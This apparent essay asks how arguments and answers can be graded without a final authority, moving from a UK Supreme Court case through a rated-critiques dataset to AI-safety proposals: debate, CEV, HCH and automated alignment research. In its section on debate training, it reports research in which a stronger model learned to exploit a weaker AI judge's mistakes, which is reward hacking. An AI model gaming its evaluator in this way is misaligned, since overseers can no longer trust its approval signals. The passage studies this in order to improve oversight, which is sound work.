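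Healthcare at Home lost a competition to supply medical services in Scotland and complained that the criteria had been unclear. European law required criteria that all reasonably well-informed and normally diligent bidders could interpret in the same way. The company produced witnesses who had understood the criteria differently from the winning bidder. In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency*, Lord Reed (2014) held for the UK Supreme Court that evidence from actual people was irrelevant, even if they were reasonable, because the reasonable man is only "a means of describing a standard applied by the court".

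So a court must decide for itself how much care is reasonable before it can say what the reasonable person would do. This would be circular as an explanation of what reasonable care is, but it is less of a problem for a court, which mainly needs a decision that is final in Hart's sense. A lower court can still apply the standard badly, and a higher court can correct it.

### Rating 951 critiques

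No authority can give a philosophical argument a final grade. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how well large language models, the programs behind chatbots, judge arguments about what they call conceptual questions. These questions, such as whether people have free will, have no answer that anyone can look up and no agreed method for settling them, but people can make progress on them by arguing.

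One approach is to grade arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is serious, especially if they know which replies the utilitarian has already given.

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

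- *Centrality*: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of the critique is true.
- *Clarity*: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- *Dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing to the criticism.
- *Single issue*: whether it sticks to one point.
- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered.

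The product of strength and centrality corresponds fairly exactly to how much a critique should reduce the confidence of a reader who at first finds the position completely convincing. If the product is 0.25, her confidence should fall by a quarter. Suppose someone argues for Z from two independent claims, each of which has a 50% chance of being true and would be enough to establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one claim cuts this to 50%, a reduction of one third, so that claim has a centrality of 1/3.

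On this scale, we have to say how much confidence in the council's argument a convinced reader should lose, rather than whether the critic of the speed camera "refutes" it. Her objection has a centrality of about 1, because the fall in accidents was the council's only evidence. The raters would still have to judge the objection's strength themselves, since the imaginary reader can't tell them how much confidence a reader ought to lose.

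They agreed closely on some examples. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because reporting somebody's moral belief isn't making a moral claim. Another critique objects that calling all her beliefs true commits you to whatever she thinks people ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. (Claude Opus 4, a language model made by Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9.)

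### Ratings before and after discussion

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, and two others 68 between them. When two raters differed widely on a critique, they discussed it, and either could add a new rating alongside the original after realising that they had missed something. Cooper also rechecked her ratings that differed most from those of the best language models.

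Cooper and colleagues tested how much raters really disagreed about 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two rated some, without seeing one another's scores. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, under instructions to change a rating only because of the arguments and never just because others disagreed. The researchers measured the differences with a weighted average across the separate scores. The raters were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the final average before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 away afterwards.

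Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this alone moved her closer to the final average, reducing the distance from 0.123 to 0.077. This suggests that much of the improvement came from taking a second look, rather than from the tiredness or politeness that can produce agreement after a long meeting. However, her own scores form part of the average. In one case, raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed about how strong the critique was.

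Three large disagreements remained. The first was about how to interpret a text. The second was about a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. The critique was that it would be odd to call somebody unfree to walk if the government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how compelling they found this comparison. In the third case, a critic of compulsory ethnic mixing in housing appealed to people's right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and the raters couldn't agree on how far the original argument had already allowed for that right.

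Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more. All six raters were involved in the project or helped with it, and people from a different philosophical tradition might not find the same comparisons compelling.

### What agreement with one expert measures

Cooper and colleagues scored language models mainly by whether they ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as Emery Cooper did. If she gives two critiques 0.9 and 0.3, a model that reverses them has an error of 0.6, while one that ranks them equally has an error of 0.3. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random rankings. Letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4's error from 0.099 to 0.094 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. All the models date from 2025 or earlier,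 so newer ones may well do better.

The error measures how well a model predicts one careful person's opinions. If a model notices a flaw that Cooper missed and ranks the critiques accordingly, its score gets worse. A successor to Cooper would do worse than a perfect imitator of her. On the weighted measure, someone who gave every critique in the test the raters' final average would have had an error of about 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.

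A model could also rank many critiques correctly just by recognising who wrote them, because model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the researchers' long ones are almost always strong.

Cooper and colleagues use Cooper's ratings as an indicator of how good a critique is. They plainly don't think the ratings make a critique good or bad, since she would then have had no reason to recheck them. Her ratings are probably a good indicator, but the team can test them only against other people's considered opinions and her own second thoughts.

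### Debate before a judge

Another way to help a fallible judge is to give her better arguments to choose between. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers before a human, who picks the winner. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than they do, because it should be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. For example, if one system claims that 8,051 is prime, the other can point to the factors 83 and 97, which the judge can easily multiply even if she would never have found them herself. In a longer debate, each system can attack the weakest step in the other's case until they reach a step that the judge can check.

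Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debates correct judges' mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were 507 people in five experiments, and weaker language models. Before and after the debate, the judges chose which statement they thought was true. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

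| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but it may partly have the same explanation as the fall in accidents at the junction. These people started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. If the debate had only made them doubt their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, roughly half the improvement. In a separate experiment, people started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading the debate. Guessing can't explain that rise, though it wasn't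 significant after a correction for the number of tests. After they discussed the debate with other people, their accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.2%.

Carro and colleagues also gave panels of language models a mixture of true and false starting beliefs and had them discuss the debates. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy that was right but outnumbered gave up its answer 16.5% of the time, while one that was wrong and outnumbered corrected itself only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. Consensus among near-identical judges is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears.

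Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's approval serves as another's reward. A model from Google's Gemini family solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. As training continued, the judge's approval rose while the solutions got worse, because the stronger model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge's approval were what made a solution correct, the rise in approval would have meant that the solutions were improving.

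The researchers then added a critic that tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. This kept the judge's verdicts fairly reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew longer and longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts.

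Both experiments test the judge against known answers, and so treat her judgement as an indicator of what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that some mathematical analyses of debate instead treat human judgements as defining what is correct, and prove that a few of these judgements are enough to catch a false claim. Zhang and colleagues define the truth independently of human judgement and allow the human to make mistakes.

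In their example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Suppose it has to meet 20 requirements and she checks one at random, over and over. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, each check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing this, so the chance that it passes 60 checks is at most:

*(19/20)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05*

More checks aren't always better. If she mistakenly sees a conflict in 1% of her checks and rejects the schedule as soon as she sees one, she will reject a perfect schedule about 45% of the time.

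Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to statements that are definitely true or false. No known random check has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing an overrated objection.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Unlike debate, which relies on an actual judge, some proposals aim at the verdicts of a judge who will never exist. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes such an objective for a very powerful and friendly AI. The reference entry of the same name on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, illustrates it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. His decision is to take box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Because he wants the diamond, his volition is to take box B.

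According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky's system would similarly predict what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then look for the desires that converge.

Fred's case is easy because he knows what he wants and lacks only one fact. Harriet has a cruel desire that she does not want. She needs more than facts, and Yudkowsky's procedure would change her to fit her present ideals. Convergence provides some protection against bad ideals that only a few people hold. But improved people might agree on very little, or on different things if they had learned in a different order.

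Yudkowsky proposed the wishes of improved humans as a goal for a machine, so he doesn't need those wishes to *make* anything right. A realist could support the goal because wiser people are more likely to recognise what matters. The improved humans are less useful for grading answers, because nobody can ask them anything. A machine would have to predict their verdicts, and we would then need some way to grade its predictions.

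### Christiano's HCH

Paul Christiano described a judge closer to ordinary people. He called it HCH, a deliberately recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH".

Suppose Maya has an hour to answer a question and a machine that she can consult. The machine answers each of her questions exactly as Maya would if she had an hour and the same machine. If M(Q, X) is the answer Maya gives to question Q when she can consult X, then:

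*HCH(Q) = M(Q, HCH)*

If Maya wants to know whether 8,051 is prime but is willing to do only one division, she can ask the machine whether any number from 2 to 45 divides it, and whether any number from 46 to 89 does. In effect, one copy of Maya takes each range, splits it in half and consults further copies. After seven rounds of splitting, every copy has at most one number to try. The copy with 83 finds that it divides 8,051, and the result passes back through the earlier copies to Maya.

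Carlsmith's ghostly checkers needed supervisors of their own, which led to an endless series of successors. Christiano's HCH avoids this because every copy has the same abilities and the same help, so none needs a better judge. Its answer is a fixed point, meaning the answer Maya would give after consulting HCH itself.

If every chain of questions ends, the answers at the bottom determine all the others. Otherwise there may be several fixed points or none. Suppose Maya always passes her question on unchanged and repeats whatever the machine tells her. "Yes" then satisfies the equation, and so does "no". If she always reverses the machine's answer, neither does. (If she gives probabilities instead, and reverses those, the equation becomes p = 1 − p. Its solution is 1/2 whatever the question was.)

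We could avoid this by limiting the number of levels. HCH₀ would be Maya on her own, HCH₁ would be Maya consulting HCH₀, and so on. But each level would then be a successor to the one below it, and we would again have to ask whether their answers ever settle.

Even a unique fixed point can be wrong. If Maya tends to overlook the effect of a freak year on accident figures, every copy she consults will too. The critic's copies might also disagree with Maya's.

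HCH also assumes that people can answer hard questions by dividing them into easy ones. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. This helped identify some invalid arguments, but the judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable. Christiano can reply that HCH would use far more people, who could ask each other questions. But nobody has shown that enough people working for an hour each can replace one person who has spent years on a subject.

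### Tasks without clear criteria

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that human judgement is reliable enough to build on. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and worry about plans to let AI systems do the research used to decide whether later systems are safe.

They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define what a bus looks like. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed, and they think this is often true of judging what a body of research implies. A system trained on human approval will tend to keep the mistakes that people don't notice. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how this can happen with a weak AI judge.

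Combining evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new AI system is safe as if it is dangerous. Someone who started with even odds and treated the papers as independent would end up 99.9% confident that the system was safe. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance that the system is dangerous is about 5% rather than 0.1%, even if every paper reported its own result correctly.

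The argument seems strong where there is a fact for people to get wrong, such as whether a system would deceive its users, but it is harder to say how common such errors are. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. We know they were wrong because experiments and a better theory eventually changed physicists' minds. So the known errors of human judgement come mostly from subjects where somebody found a way to check. We can reasonably expect similar errors elsewhere, but we can't estimate their number from these examples.

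The aether is also a problem for anyone who treats agreement as the standard. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists "objective truth" among the properties that make it easy to train AI on a task, and explains it as everyone agreeing what good solutions are. Nineteenth-century physicists could have met that condition and still trained a machine to defend the aether theory, which was false.

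*LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties whose ground truth is human judgement from those whose ground truth is in the world. It makes less sense to worry that everybody is systematically wrong about the first kind, such as which jokes are funny. A grader of jokes who predicts what sober and attentive audiences enjoy may be doing all that the task requires, whereas a grader of safety research who predicts what reviewers like may be failing to judge the quality of the research. The strength of an objection is hard to assign to either kind.

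Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods of supervision on tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, and on finished research whose results the AI hasn't seen. A council could similarly test its graders by showing them the first year's accident figures from junctions where a later comparison revealed whether the cameras had worked, and seeing who spotted the misleading figures. It would then have good reason to trust those graders' judgements about new cameras. But it could still only compare graders with one another when they judge whether an objection amounts to a refutation.
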